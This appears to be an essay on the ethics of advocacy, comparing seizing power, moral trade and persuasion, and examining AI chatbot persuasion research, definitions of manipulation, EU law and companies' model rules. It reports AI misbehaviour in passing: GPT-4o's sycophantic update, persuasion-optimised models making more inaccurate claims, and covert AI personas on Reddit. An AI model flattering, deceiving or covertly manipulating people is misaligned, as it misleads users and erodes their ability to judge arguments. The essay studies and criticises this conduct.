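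*Curriculum and Ideology* (Davide Cantoni and colleagues, 2017) has a cleaner comparison, because Chinese provinces introduced new school textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010. The economists surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University. Those who had used the new books had more favourable views of China's government and were more sceptical of free markets, as officials had intended. The evidence that the books also changed students' behaviour was mixed. These were elite students who had left school only recently, and the government that taught them was still in power, so the study can't show how long the effect would last without that government.

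Compulsion can also backfire. After the First World War, several American states stopped schools from teaching in German. Vasiliki Fouka (2020), in *Backlash*, found that the German-American children affected by these laws were later more likely to marry other German-Americans and to give their children distinctively German names. They were also less likely to volunteer to fight in the Second World War.

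One possible reason for the difference is that German-American children had parents and churches that could tell them the law was an insult, whereas the Nazis and the Chinese government controlled far more of what children heard. This explanation would fit Peirce's view that authority fails where people can compare their beliefs with those of others, but four studies of such different policies can't establish it.

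Some imposed values have later passed the acceptance test too. Forethought cites the spread of democratic values in Germany and Japan after 1945 as an example of agreement reached through pressure. The Allies occupied both countries and demanded democratic constitutions. But Germans and Japanese have since been free to criticise democracy in the press and vote for parties that would change it, and most have continued to support it. Their acceptance counts by Williams's principle because the occupiers no longer produce it. Someone who seized power to impose her views on chickens could cite this precedent only if she were willing to let people repeal her laws.

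### Trading with people who disagree

Advocates can also bargain for some of what they want, without changing anyone's values or forcing anyone to obey. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this moral trade. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter. If he agrees to recycle and she agrees to stop littering, both think the world has improved.

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, uses an example to show how much groups with opposed aims can gain from a trade. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to remove most of them because wild animals suffer. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning total control, and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0. The expected value of fighting is then 50 for each side. The ecologists care more about majestic animals and the variety of species than about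 the number of insects, so the two sides could agree to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. Tomasik supposes that this would be worth about 60 to each side, with no risk of losing everything.

The terms of a deal depend on each side's chance of winning a fight. Suppose the welfarists have only a 20 per cent chance, and that any deal worth *a* to them is worth at most 100 − *a*²/100 to the ecologists. Fighting is then worth 20 to the welfarists and 80 to the ecologists. A standard solution, from the mathematician John Nash, is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting, (*a* − 20) × (100 − *a*²/100 − 80). Tomasik finds that this gives the welfarists about 34 and the ecologists about 88. Both do better than they would by fighting, but the weaker side gets much less, however good its arguments are.

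Persuasion can therefore improve a later bargain. If the welfarists first won enough converts to have an even chance of winning the fight, the same formula would give them about 61 instead of 34. Tomasik warns small movements that expect to grow against settling too early. Waiting is also risky, and he compares such movements to Groupon, which turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that two years later.

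Some groups have little to trade with each other. Forethought imagines two people who both want to fill the world with worship, but of different gods, and who would each gain more by dealing with an environmentalist. Tomasik notes that offers of money can make people less willing to compromise on something they hold sacred. He also describes someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. She would value an even chance of getting all the available matter twice as much as a guaranteed half, so she would rather fight than share.

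Threats are a more serious weakness. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he pays her. Suppose carrying out the threat would cost her 1 and be as bad for him as losing 40. He would be better off paying any amount less than 40, as long as she keeps her word. Forethought observes that, whether or not he pays, Bob will probably think the world would have been better if Alice had never existed.

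People with correct values could do badly in a world where such threats are common. They may be less willing than others to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. If people did carry them out, a small amount of deliberate cruelty could cancel out a great deal of good, particularly if suffering matters more than happiness. Forethought thinks it is worth giving up a lot to prevent these threats, but isn't sure any legal system could do so reliably.

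Persuasion is less exposed to threats, because threatening someone doesn't strengthen the arguments against her views. But threats can keep people from speaking, as they did in Paris. Persuading people to care about animals also gives an extortionist more people to threaten. A ruler who has disarmed every rival may be safe from extortion by them, but she first has to get through the struggle for power, and afterwards she depends on soldiers to stay in power.

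Bargains also vary in how easily people can correct them. The campaigner's agreement with a farmer might expire after five years, which would let both reconsider it. Forethought suggests that very advanced AI could enforce contracts that nobody can break. Such contracts would make it safer to trade with people one doesn't trust, but if both sides had overlooked a third group's suffering, nobody could fix the mistake without breaking the deal.

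Tomasik also asks whether persuasion belongs in a world of compromise, since a campaigner against the death penalty may seem only to move support from one side to the other. He thinks the answer depends on her methods. If she uses evidence and clear reasoning, people who want to be well informed gain by listening to her, even if her opponents argue just as well and opinion doesn't change. If both sides use smears and ominous music, they would do better to cancel part of their campaigns and give the money to something they both support. Ord made a similar proposal in 2008 for charities on opposite sides of the gun and abortion debates.

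Persuasion is harder to defend to someone who doesn't want to change. Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him want to kill people, because it went against his present values. Tomasik grants that by the same reasoning, even a good argument against slavery harms a farmer who supports slavery and wants to keep supporting it. He suggests offering the farmer something in return for listening, such as a couple of shirts. This is perhaps too generous to the farmer. It treats his wish to keep his opinion as a reason not to argue with him, though he can walk away from an argument. It also leaves out the interests of the people he would enslave, who couldn't leave.

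### A toy model of seizure and persuasion

A simple model helps show when an advocate might be tempted to seize power. A future governed by correct values counts as 1 and any other future as 0. The chance that the advocate's values are correct is *p*, and the chance that an attempt to seize power succeeds is *q*. If she tries to seize power, correct values prevail only if she succeeds and is right, so her expected result is *qp*.

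If she relies on persuasion, open debate must first survive, which it does with probability *r*. Correct values then win with probability *h* if she holds and argues for them, or *c* if she is mistaken and others have to argue for them. The expected result is *r*[*ph* + (1 − *p*)*c*], where *p* is the probability that her values are correct.

All the numbers here are invented. With *q* = 0.5, *r* = 0.7, *h* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.3, the results are:

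| Chance that the advocate is right (*p*) | Seizure | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

Seizure does better once *p* is above about 0.58. Persuasion depends much less on *p*, because debate can still lead to correct values when the advocate is wrong, whereas a mistaken ruler who silences her critics gets nothing. Anyone who accepts these numbers and is 90 per cent sure of her values has a reason to seize power, and choosing different numbers to hide that would be dishonest.

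The model leaves out the harm done by seizing power. At *p* = 0.9 seizure scores about 0.11 higher, but this advantage disappears if the harm from the killing, imprisonment and fear that the attempt involves exceeds about 11 per cent of what correct values are worth. The model also treats all wrong outcomes as equally bad, although people who reach a wrong conclusion in open debate can go on arguing about it.

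Rivals who learn that the advocate is planning a coup may also attempt one first, which would lower both *q* and the chance that open debate survives. But the model undervalues seizure in one respect, because it counts every failed attempt as 0. If debate had a 35 per cent chance of surviving a failure, seizure would score 0.53 at *p* = 0.9 instead of 0.45.

The advocate is likely to overestimate *q*. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. But she also has to stay in power and find successors who share her values. If half of the successful plotters do both, *q* falls to 0.25, and seizure scores 0.23 at *p* = 0.9, well below persuasion.

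She may also overestimate *p*. The earlier advocate was 90 per cent sure of each of ten independent commitments, which made *p* only about 0.35. At that value, seizure scores 0.18 and persuasion 0.26.

Locke's point about churches makes the problem worse. Imagine ten groups with incompatible values, each 90 per cent sure that it is right. At most one of them can be, so their average chance of being right is no more than 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, seizure scores 0.05 and persuasion 0.22. Yet if each group put its own 90 per cent into the model, all ten would decide to seize power.

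## Where AI persuasion becomes manipulation

Manipulation could give an advocate some of the control that seizing power would, without the use of force. If she can influence people in ways they don't notice or can't resist, they may vote to ban chicken farming and believe it was their own idea. AI makes this more tempting, because one chatbot can hold millions of private conversations at once and, at least in writing, already changes minds better than champion debaters do. But in those conversations it mostly states facts, which sounds more like persuasion than manipulation.

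### What counts as manipulation

Most people would call it manipulative to nag, sulk, exaggerate the risks of a choice, or make someone feel guilty for disagreeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys the philosophical literature and finds no agreed account of what these tactics have in common.

One suggested definition of manipulation, influence that bypasses reason, leaves out guilt trips. It would fit subliminal advertising if that worked the way people imagine, with a message too brief to notice making someone want a Coke. But if the campaigner guilt-trips her brother by saying he would give up eggs if he loved her, he has to think about what she said. A broader definition that covered every influence other than rational argument would wrongly include graphic warnings about smoking, an appeal to imagine yourself in someone else's place,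 and a smart shirt at a job interview.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation and says 90 per cent of patients survive it, instead of saying 10 per cent die. Some evidence suggests that the first wording gets more people to agree, and few of them would realise that the wording had affected them. A teenager who nags his parents for a phone is a harder case for the definition, because nagging can seem manipulative even though nothing about it is hidden.

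Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago does both to Othello by convincing him that his wife is unfaithful and making him intensely jealous. Nagging is a problem for this account too, since parents may give in to a child who nags for a phone without believing anything false. Noggle answered in 2025 that these parents make another kind of mistake, because they act against their own better judgement. But they might sensibly decide that some peace is worth the price of a phone, in which case they aren't acting against their judgement.

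Noggle's account is also hard to apply when people disagree about values. Suppose the campaigner shows a film that fills viewers with horror at an ordinary hen barn. Horror is the right response if hens matter as much as she thinks, but it is excessive if the farmer is right. Some philosophers would judge the film by which of them is correct, so the two sides couldn't agree on whether it was manipulative until they agreed on how much hens matter. Others would judge it by what the campaigner believes, but then a sincere fanatic could stir up any emotion he shares without manipulating anyone.

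Michael Klenk (2022) thinks manipulators are careless, in that they want a result and don't care whether their method shows the other person any reason for it. Software that tries thousands of messages and keeps whichever raises the most money fits this description well, even if nobody meant to mislead anyone. A harder case is a charity worker who sends out an accurate leaflet about hens' broken bones only because it did best in a trial. She is careless in Klenk's sense, but her readers got good reasons and could check them, so it seems odd to say she manipulated them.

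Chatbots make it important to decide whether manipulation requires intent, because they may not have intentions in the way people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several options, including saying that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or holding designers responsible if they didn't take enough care to prevent manipulation. Holding the designer responsible seems right for an advocate who sets up a chatbot to spread her values. She chose the goal and can read the transcripts, so she can't excuse herself by saying that the software found the method.

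Anne Barnhill suggests that agreeing on a definition of manipulation often matters less than identifying what worries people about a particular influence and asking whether it really is a problem. An advocate can do this without waiting for philosophers to agree, but she first needs to know what AI persuaders do.

### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated the statement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

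Ordinary people raised agreement by 4.7 points more than the neutral chat did. Professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, raised it by 6.9 points. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare for about eight hours and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and AI beat them by 4.6 points.

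Forty-three of the debaters then returned for coaching. They practised against the AI system that had beaten them, and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance, and was still 4.1 points below the AI's.

The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half to reply. Based on each group's averages, an AI system wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation and a coached debater wrote fewer than 300. When the researchers held AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

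Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive than humans because it makes more claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in how much they changed people's minds. But 13 groups is a small sample, and limiting the AI systems changed their speed, length and number of claims all at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of claims. People may also treat a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case without considering each one.

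The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI system increased it by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated the AI system as more empathetic than the canvassers. However, people may give away a bonus they have just received more readily than money they already had.

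### Persuasiveness and accuracy

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger study, helps explain why some AI systems are more persuasive than others. In the study, 19 AI models argued about 707 political issues with almost 77,000 British adults. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. The later stage of training, in which developers shape how a model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this stage were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness.

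The researchers also built a second AI system to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. So a group with little money could build an effective persuader without being bound by the big AI companies' rules.

Of eight strategies the researchers told the models to use, giving facts and evidence worked best. It changed opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers just told the models to be as persuasive as they could. Asking sympathetic questions, as Kalla and Broockman's canvassers did, worked worse than that basic instruction. In door-to-door canvassing, stories had worked better than arguments alone, which had no effect. AI systems may be bad at sympathy, or a canvasser may not have time in five minutes to give as much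 evidence as a chatbot can.

Whatever made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o focused on facts and evidence, fact-checking software rated 62 per cent of its claims accurate, compared with 78 per cent when it used other strategies. An AI system with every setting chosen to maximize persuasion would change opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at first. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly seven of them inaccurate.

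The inaccurate claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling one model to make up evidence led to slightly more false claims but didn't make it more persuasive. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, requiring the model to be accurate did weaken its case for conspiracy theories. But political questions usually have plenty of true evidence on both sides, so a model doesn't need to lie to be persuasive.

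Listeners can't be relied on to notice the errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with how far people changed their minds. Unless somebody makes sure that the claims are true, piling them up is what Alexander calls a symmetric method, one that works as well for false views as for true ones.

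### Voters, months later

David Rand and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they told the chatbots to be respectful, stick to facts and acknowledge the voter's views. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that the larger effect was four times that of the video advertisements used in 2016 and 2020.

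The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, at up to 10 points. Rand said in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that roughly one in ten people there changed how they said they would vote. In all three countries, the chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, though all the chatbots were told to be factual. An honest campaigner who relied on such a chatbot could mislead voters without knowing it.

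Participants in these experiments knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and none had to vote on the spot. Kalla and Broockman found that ordinary campaigning has no average effect on general elections, perhaps because voters barely pay attention to it. Voters at home, unlike survey participants, aren't paid to stay in the conversation and can close the chat window.

The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the 2026 experiments, the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who answered about policy, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations. A single conversation with AI therefore does little lasting harm or good to someone's judgement.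 Nobody has measured the effect of talking to the same chatbot every day for a year.

Participants in all these studies volunteered for online research, and people who wouldn't volunteer may respond differently. The human persuaders in the 2026 study were strangers who had to type and couldn't paste in prepared text, so the results don't show that AI would be more persuasive than a friend talking in person or a politician at a rally. The results are much better evidence about text messages, forums and chatbots, where much political argument now happens.

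### Hard cases

Suppose the campaigner's chatbot sends the farmer 37 claims about hens in a quarter of an hour. All of them are true, nothing is hidden, and he ends up with no false beliefs. But checking each claim for two minutes would take him over an hour, so he can't examine most of them as they arrive, and he may give in because he has run out of replies. However, AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders' did, and opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner, which suggests that people don't just give in. Sending so many claims is persuasion if he can keep the list and return to it next week, but it is closer to manipulation if the chatbot presses him to sign a pledge before he has read the list.

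Personal tailoring has had a worse reputation than the evidence supports. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political advertisements worked better when they matched people's personalities, and warned of a "manipulation machine" that would exploit each person's vulnerabilities. But *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant difference between tailored and untailored messages, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear gain from tailoring. The 2025 study of 707 issues, which was large enough to detect a small gain, found that tailoring added 0.4 points to the 8.5-point effect of untailored messages.

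Good teachers tailor their arguments too. If a farmer worries about costs and a campaigner talks to him about costs, he learns something relevant to his decision. It would be different if the campaigner found out that he was anxious about money and sent him frightening messages late at night. Private tailoring also removes a safeguard, even when each message is fair. A campaigner who promised farmers higher prices and shoppers lower ones at a public meeting would soon be caught, but a chatbot can tell each group what it wants to hear without the other finding out.

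A chatbot can flatter people without anyone planning it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started praising almost anything users said. The company said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions, such as thumbs-up clicks. This is the carelessness Klenk describes, since the training rewarded what people liked to hear and nobody checked whether the praise was deserved. Noggle's account also applies, because a flattered person thinks better of her ideas than she should. If a chatbot tells the farmer he is unusually thoughtful just before asking him to reconsider his barns, the compliment gives him no information about hens.

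An AI companion that argues for a view is harder to judge. A lonely man might talk to the same companion every evening for a year, until one night it begins to argue against eating meat. Even if it does so openly and with good arguments, he might agree mainly because he doesn't want to disappoint it. Human friends have this power too, as Lofland and Stark's converts showed. But a friend can be persuaded in return, and influences only a few people. A company could change the views that a million companions argue for overnight, and none of their users could talk the company out of it.

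Undisclosed sponsorship is the clearest case of the five. If an animal charity secretly pays for a chatbot to recommend vegetarian recipes, every recipe may be excellent and every health claim true. But the user falsely believes the advice is disinterested, so she doesn't ask what the chatbot has left out. The case involves hidden influence, faulty belief and carelessness, even though the charity means well.

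### What an advocate loses by manipulating people

Manipulation isn't always wrong on balance. Few people would blame an interrogator for manipulating a terrorist into revealing where he hid a bomb, or a friend who uses a guilt trip to stop a woman from returning to a violent partner. The interrogator knows there is a bomb, and the friend is helping the woman stick to her own decision. An advocate for chickens may feel that she faces a similar emergency, but she would be manipulating people into changing their values on the strength of a moral view that might be mistaken. She would also lose what made persuasion worth choosing over force.

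People who accept a value because they were manipulated don't hold it for their own reasons, so their agreement fails Bernard Williams's test. If a chatbot exploited a farmer's loneliness to get him to change his barns, he could defend the change to his neighbours only by repeating what the chatbot told him. He would also have nothing to help him resist another chatbot that exploited his loneliness.

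The advocate also learns less about whether she is right. Suppose she thinks her view has an even chance of being correct, and that an honest argument would convince 60 per cent of audiences if the view is correct and 30 per cent if it isn't. If she wins over an audience with that argument, the chance that she is right rises to two in three. If she uses a technique that convinces 60 per cent of audiences whether or not her view is correct, the chance stays at one in two however many audiences she wins over.

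Manipulation also makes a person's errors harder for others to correct. Someone who changed her mind because of a statistic can change it back if the statistic turns out to be wrong. If flattery changed her mind, there is no such claim to correct, and she may sincerely offer reasons that had no part in her decision. Her friends could refute all of those reasons without changing her mind.

Finally, people may find out that they were manipulated. In one of Costello and colleagues' experiments, the deception harmed the cause it served once participants learned of it. Suppose manipulation wins 600 people out of 1,000 and honest argument wins 400, and that there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the manipulation is exposed and all 600 leave. After four years the manipulator would have 394 of them on average, fewer than the honest advocate's 400 if all of hers stay. These numbers are invented,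 and many people would probably keep their new views even after a scandal. A chatbot that talks to each person alone may also be much harder to expose than a newspaper that prints lies.

### Tests an advocate can apply

An advocate can ask whether her method would still work if people knew about it. In 2025 the moderators of Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had been secretly posting comments written by AI. Some of the accounts posed as a trauma counsellor or a rape survivor. The forum's users had agreed to hear arguments that might change their minds, but nobody had asked them whether they would accept invented personal histories as evidence. They were furious, and the researchers decided not to publish.

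Whether disclosure makes a message less persuasive depends on what the advocate discloses. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and persuaded them less when they thought it was politically biased. It was arguing for the consensus of economists, so their suspicion probably kept some of them from giving up false beliefs. A method can therefore be honest even if disclosure makes it somewhat less persuasive. The advocate should worry if disclosure would remove nearly all of the effect, or if she would be ashamed for people to find out what she was doing.

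She can also ask whether people can answer back. The farmer needs time to check what he hears, a way to reply that might change what the other side does, and freedom to leave without losing anything he cares about. Holding a chatbot to human speed would give him more time, but in the 2026 experiments it reduced the effect by about four points, and people felt they had learned less. Letting him keep a written record with sources wouldn't slow the chatbot down.

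The disclosure test misses nagging, which everyone can see, but nagging does badly on the freedom to leave. Neither test catches an open, polite conversation full of errors, so the advocate should also ask whether the method would work just as well for a false claim. Applied to the hard cases, the tests give roughly these answers:

| Method | Would it survive disclosure? | Can the person answer back? | Would it work as well for a false claim? |
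|---|---|---|---|
| A flood of accurate facts | Mostly | Only if he has time to check them | Less well, provided someone enforces accuracy |
| Arguments tailored to his concerns | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless he checks them |
| Messages tailored to his anxieties | No | Hardly, while he is frightened | Yes |
| Flattery | Rarely | Yes, though he may not want to | Yes |
| A companion that advocates | If it was open about its aims from the start | Yes, but he may fear losing it | Yes |
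| Undisclosed sponsorship | No | Not about who is paying | Yes |

A method can fail the last test and still be acceptable. Telling a true story works about as well for mistaken causes as for correct ones, and a ban on every symmetric method would leave the advocate with very few. But if a method fails all three tests, she is no longer giving people reasons they can examine and reject.

### The law and the companies' own rules

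The European Union's AI Act bans a narrower range of manipulation. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in ways that cause such harm. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

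The European Commission published guidelines on these bans the same month. They exclude lawful persuasion, which they describe as open about its aims, based on accurate information and respectful of people's ability to decide freely. Under the guidelines, a system can fall under the ban even if nobody intended it to manipulate, for example because it learned manipulative techniques in training. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the bans.

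Most of the hard cases would probably be legal under Article 5 because its ban requires significant harm. A man who gives up meat to please his AI companion has arguably lost some control over his own values, but significant harm would be difficult to prove. Other EU rules cover part of the gap. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, and paid political advertisements must name their sponsor. But an advocate could obey all of these rules and still fail every test in the table, so the law is a poor guide to whether she is persuading people or manipulating them.

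AI companies have set stricter rules for their own models. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, barred them from steering users towards an agenda of their own. It also barred them from helping anyone manipulate the political views of particular people or groups, but allowed general political persuasion such as a campaign speech. OpenAI's usage policies go further and forbid customers to use its models for political campaigning or lobbying. In April 2025, however, the company removed persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities it tracks before releasing a model. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list that September.

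Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, it should take that as a sign that something has gone wrong. This is much the same as the disclosure test. Claude may still write a one-sided essay if a user asks for one.

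Written rules don't guarantee how a model will behave, as Costello and colleagues' experiments showed when Claude argued for conspiracy theories. Even rules that work would leave AI companies with much influence. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, if everyone argues through the same few AI systems, whoever decides which positions those systems will defend can bias a debate without taking part in it. An advocate whose view the companies consider too extreme might then be unable to use the most persuasive system available, while her opponents can.

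## Restraint when rivals manipulate

Suppose the campaigner uses only methods that pass these tests, and an egg producers' association hires a firm that ignores the tests. The firm runs thousands of chatbots that pose as worried parents and tell shoppers, falsely, that eggs from uncaged hens have poisoned their children. Many shoppers believe it, and the campaigner's staff ask why they should keep posting leaflets that cite sources.

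### The manipulation game

Suppose each side gets 3 points if both argue honestly. A side that manipulates takes converts worth 2 points from the other, but it also leaves the public more confused and suspicious, so each side loses 1 point. A lone manipulator therefore gets 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, and its honest opponent gets 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. If both manipulate, the converts cancel out and each side loses 1 point twice, which leaves each with 3 − 2 = 1. In the table, the campaigner's points come first.

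| | Rival argues honestly | Rival manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **Campaigner argues honestly** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Campaigner manipulates** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The campaigner gets one more point by manipulating, whatever her rival does, and the same is true for him. If both manipulate for this reason, they get 1 point each, but they would have got 3 each if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

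Rivals face a dilemma over manipulation only because it leaves the public unable to tell a good argument from a bad one. Any converts one side wins, the other loses, so if neither side minded living among such people, a truce would save them only the cost of the chatbots.

A truce is easier to keep if the two sides expect to meet again. Suppose each side stays honest until it catches the other manipulating, and manipulates from then on. A side that breaks the truce gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 1 instead of 3 in every later one. If *w* is the chance that each round is followed by another, staying honest is worth 3/(1 − *w*) and breaking the truce is worth 4 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Honesty does at least as well if *w* is one third or more.

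Manipulation that is hard to detect makes the truce more fragile. If a side that manipulates in every round has a chance *d* of being caught each time, honesty does at least as well as manipulation only if *w*(1 + 2*d*) is at least 1. When *d* is 50 per cent, *w* must be at least 50 per cent, but when *d* is 5 per cent, *w* must be at least about 91 per cent. A known final round is worse still. Nobody has anything to lose by cheating in it, which removes the reason for honesty in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

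Permanent retaliation is dangerous when people make mistakes, since the campaigner's own chatbot might invent a statistic without her knowing. Milder rules also deter manipulation. If she overlooked one offence in three and responded to the rest with manipulation of her own, a rival who always manipulated would average 2 points a round, fewer than the 3 he would get if both stayed honest.

Cheating can also damage a speaker's reputation with other people who hear about it. Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* reviews why people listen to someone they know wants to change their minds. One reason is that they can verify the speaker's claims, and another is that the speaker cares about being known as honest. Once people learn that a speaker is a chatbot using a false name, they have neither reason to listen to it.

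In *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that a low chance of detection protects cheats less than it seems to. If people catch only 5 per cent of some kind of bad behaviour instead of 50 per cent, they see a tenth as many cases, so each one should change their opinion of the culprit about ten times as much. This gives a named person a good reason to behave well when she thinks nobody is looking, but it is a much weaker reason for a firm that can close its accounts and open new ones.

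### What restraint costs

The log-odds of a view change each year by its conversion advantage. Suppose half the public holds the correct view, its advantage in honest debate is 0.05 a year, and a rival's manipulation reduces that advantage by 0.15. If the campaigner for the correct view keeps arguing honestly, its log-odds fall by 0.10 a year. If she manipulates as effectively as he does, her manipulation cancels his and the advantage returns to 0.05, but only if people can still tell good arguments from bad. If they stop trusting anybody, her better arguments no longer help and the advantage is zero.

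| What happens | Advantage per year | Share after 10 years | Share after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| She shows restraint and he continues | −0.10 | 27% | 5% |
| She matches him and people can still judge | +0.05 | 62% | 82% |
| She matches him and trust collapses | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| She shows restraint and he stops after 10 years | −0.10, then +0.05 | 27% | 50% |

On these invented numbers, matching her rivals' manipulation leaves her with more supporters after ten years than doing nothing, even if it destroys trust. Restraint catches up only if the manipulation ends. In the last row, support for her view equals that in the trust-collapse case after 30 years and reaches 73 per cent after 50. That would not help an advocate who expects a decision within ten years.

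The table covers support on only one issue, but a collapse of trust would also damage debates on every other issue, including those where the campaigner is mistaken and needs correcting. Her rival may be just as sure that he is right. He can then do the same calculation with the 0.05 on his side and conclude that he is the one defending himself.

A rival who knows that his arguments are worse has less reason to want a truce. He loses 0.05 a year in honest debate but loses no ground if trust collapses. The American tobacco companies were in this position. An executive at one of them wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product."

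To stop losing support without deceiving anyone, the campaigner has to cut the effect of the manipulation from 0.15 to 0.05 or make up the 0.10 difference in other ways. Accurate, moving films about hens would be enough if they gained her 0.10 a year. Alexander would use symmetric methods like these in defence, but in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* he says that showing people speeches and documentaries over and over works only for a while. His lasting remedy is to teach people to tell truth from falsehood so well that nobody can fool them.

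### Civil norms without an enforcer

Alexander rejects lies, insults and harassment. *In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization* (2014) is his reply to an activist who thought that using a weapon had no effect on whether others would use it against him. Alexander imagines Catholics and Protestants who kill one another until they agree to stop, then persecute one another by law until they agree to end that too, with both sides better off after each agreement.

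Governments can enforce those agreements, but they can't do much about most political lies. Alexander thinks people still hold back. He describes a politician who claimed his opponent had supported President Obama's economic policies 97 per cent of the time. The figure was real but covered votes on every subject. The politician could have invented a worse figure, and Alexander suggests he didn't because people still expect some punishment for lying outright.

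He argues that norms like this can survive if honest people prefer one another's company and exclude those who cheat, since others will want to join a pleasant group. He admits that he can't fully explain where such norms come from. When he lived in Ireland, a woman who opposed abortion and thought he shared responsibility for killing millions of babies invited him to dinner, and he sent her a thank-you card.

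His best argument concerns his own mistakes. He used to think that transgender people were making it up or looking for attention, but he believed on principle that he should leave them alone and object when others tried to get them fired. When he changed his mind, he had much less to regret than he would have had if he had spent those years harassing them. The campaigner can't be sure which of her beliefs she will come to regret, so she has the same reason for restraint.

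Alexander's historical evidence is weaker. He lists people who won without fighting dirty, including the early Christians, Gandhi and Martin Luther King, but a list of winners can't show how often restraint succeeds. It also includes Aung San Suu Kyi, whose elected government the Burmese army overthrew in 2021. He concedes that non-violence did little for Jews under the Nazis, and that restraint needs some existing norms to build on.

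Alfour (2023), in *For Civilization and Against Niceness*, objects that Alexander confuses breaking civil norms with being unpleasant. The distinction matters when a rival cheats. If the campaigner publicly names the firm behind the chatbots, its directors will find this very unpleasant, but she hasn't broken any rule she would want them to keep.

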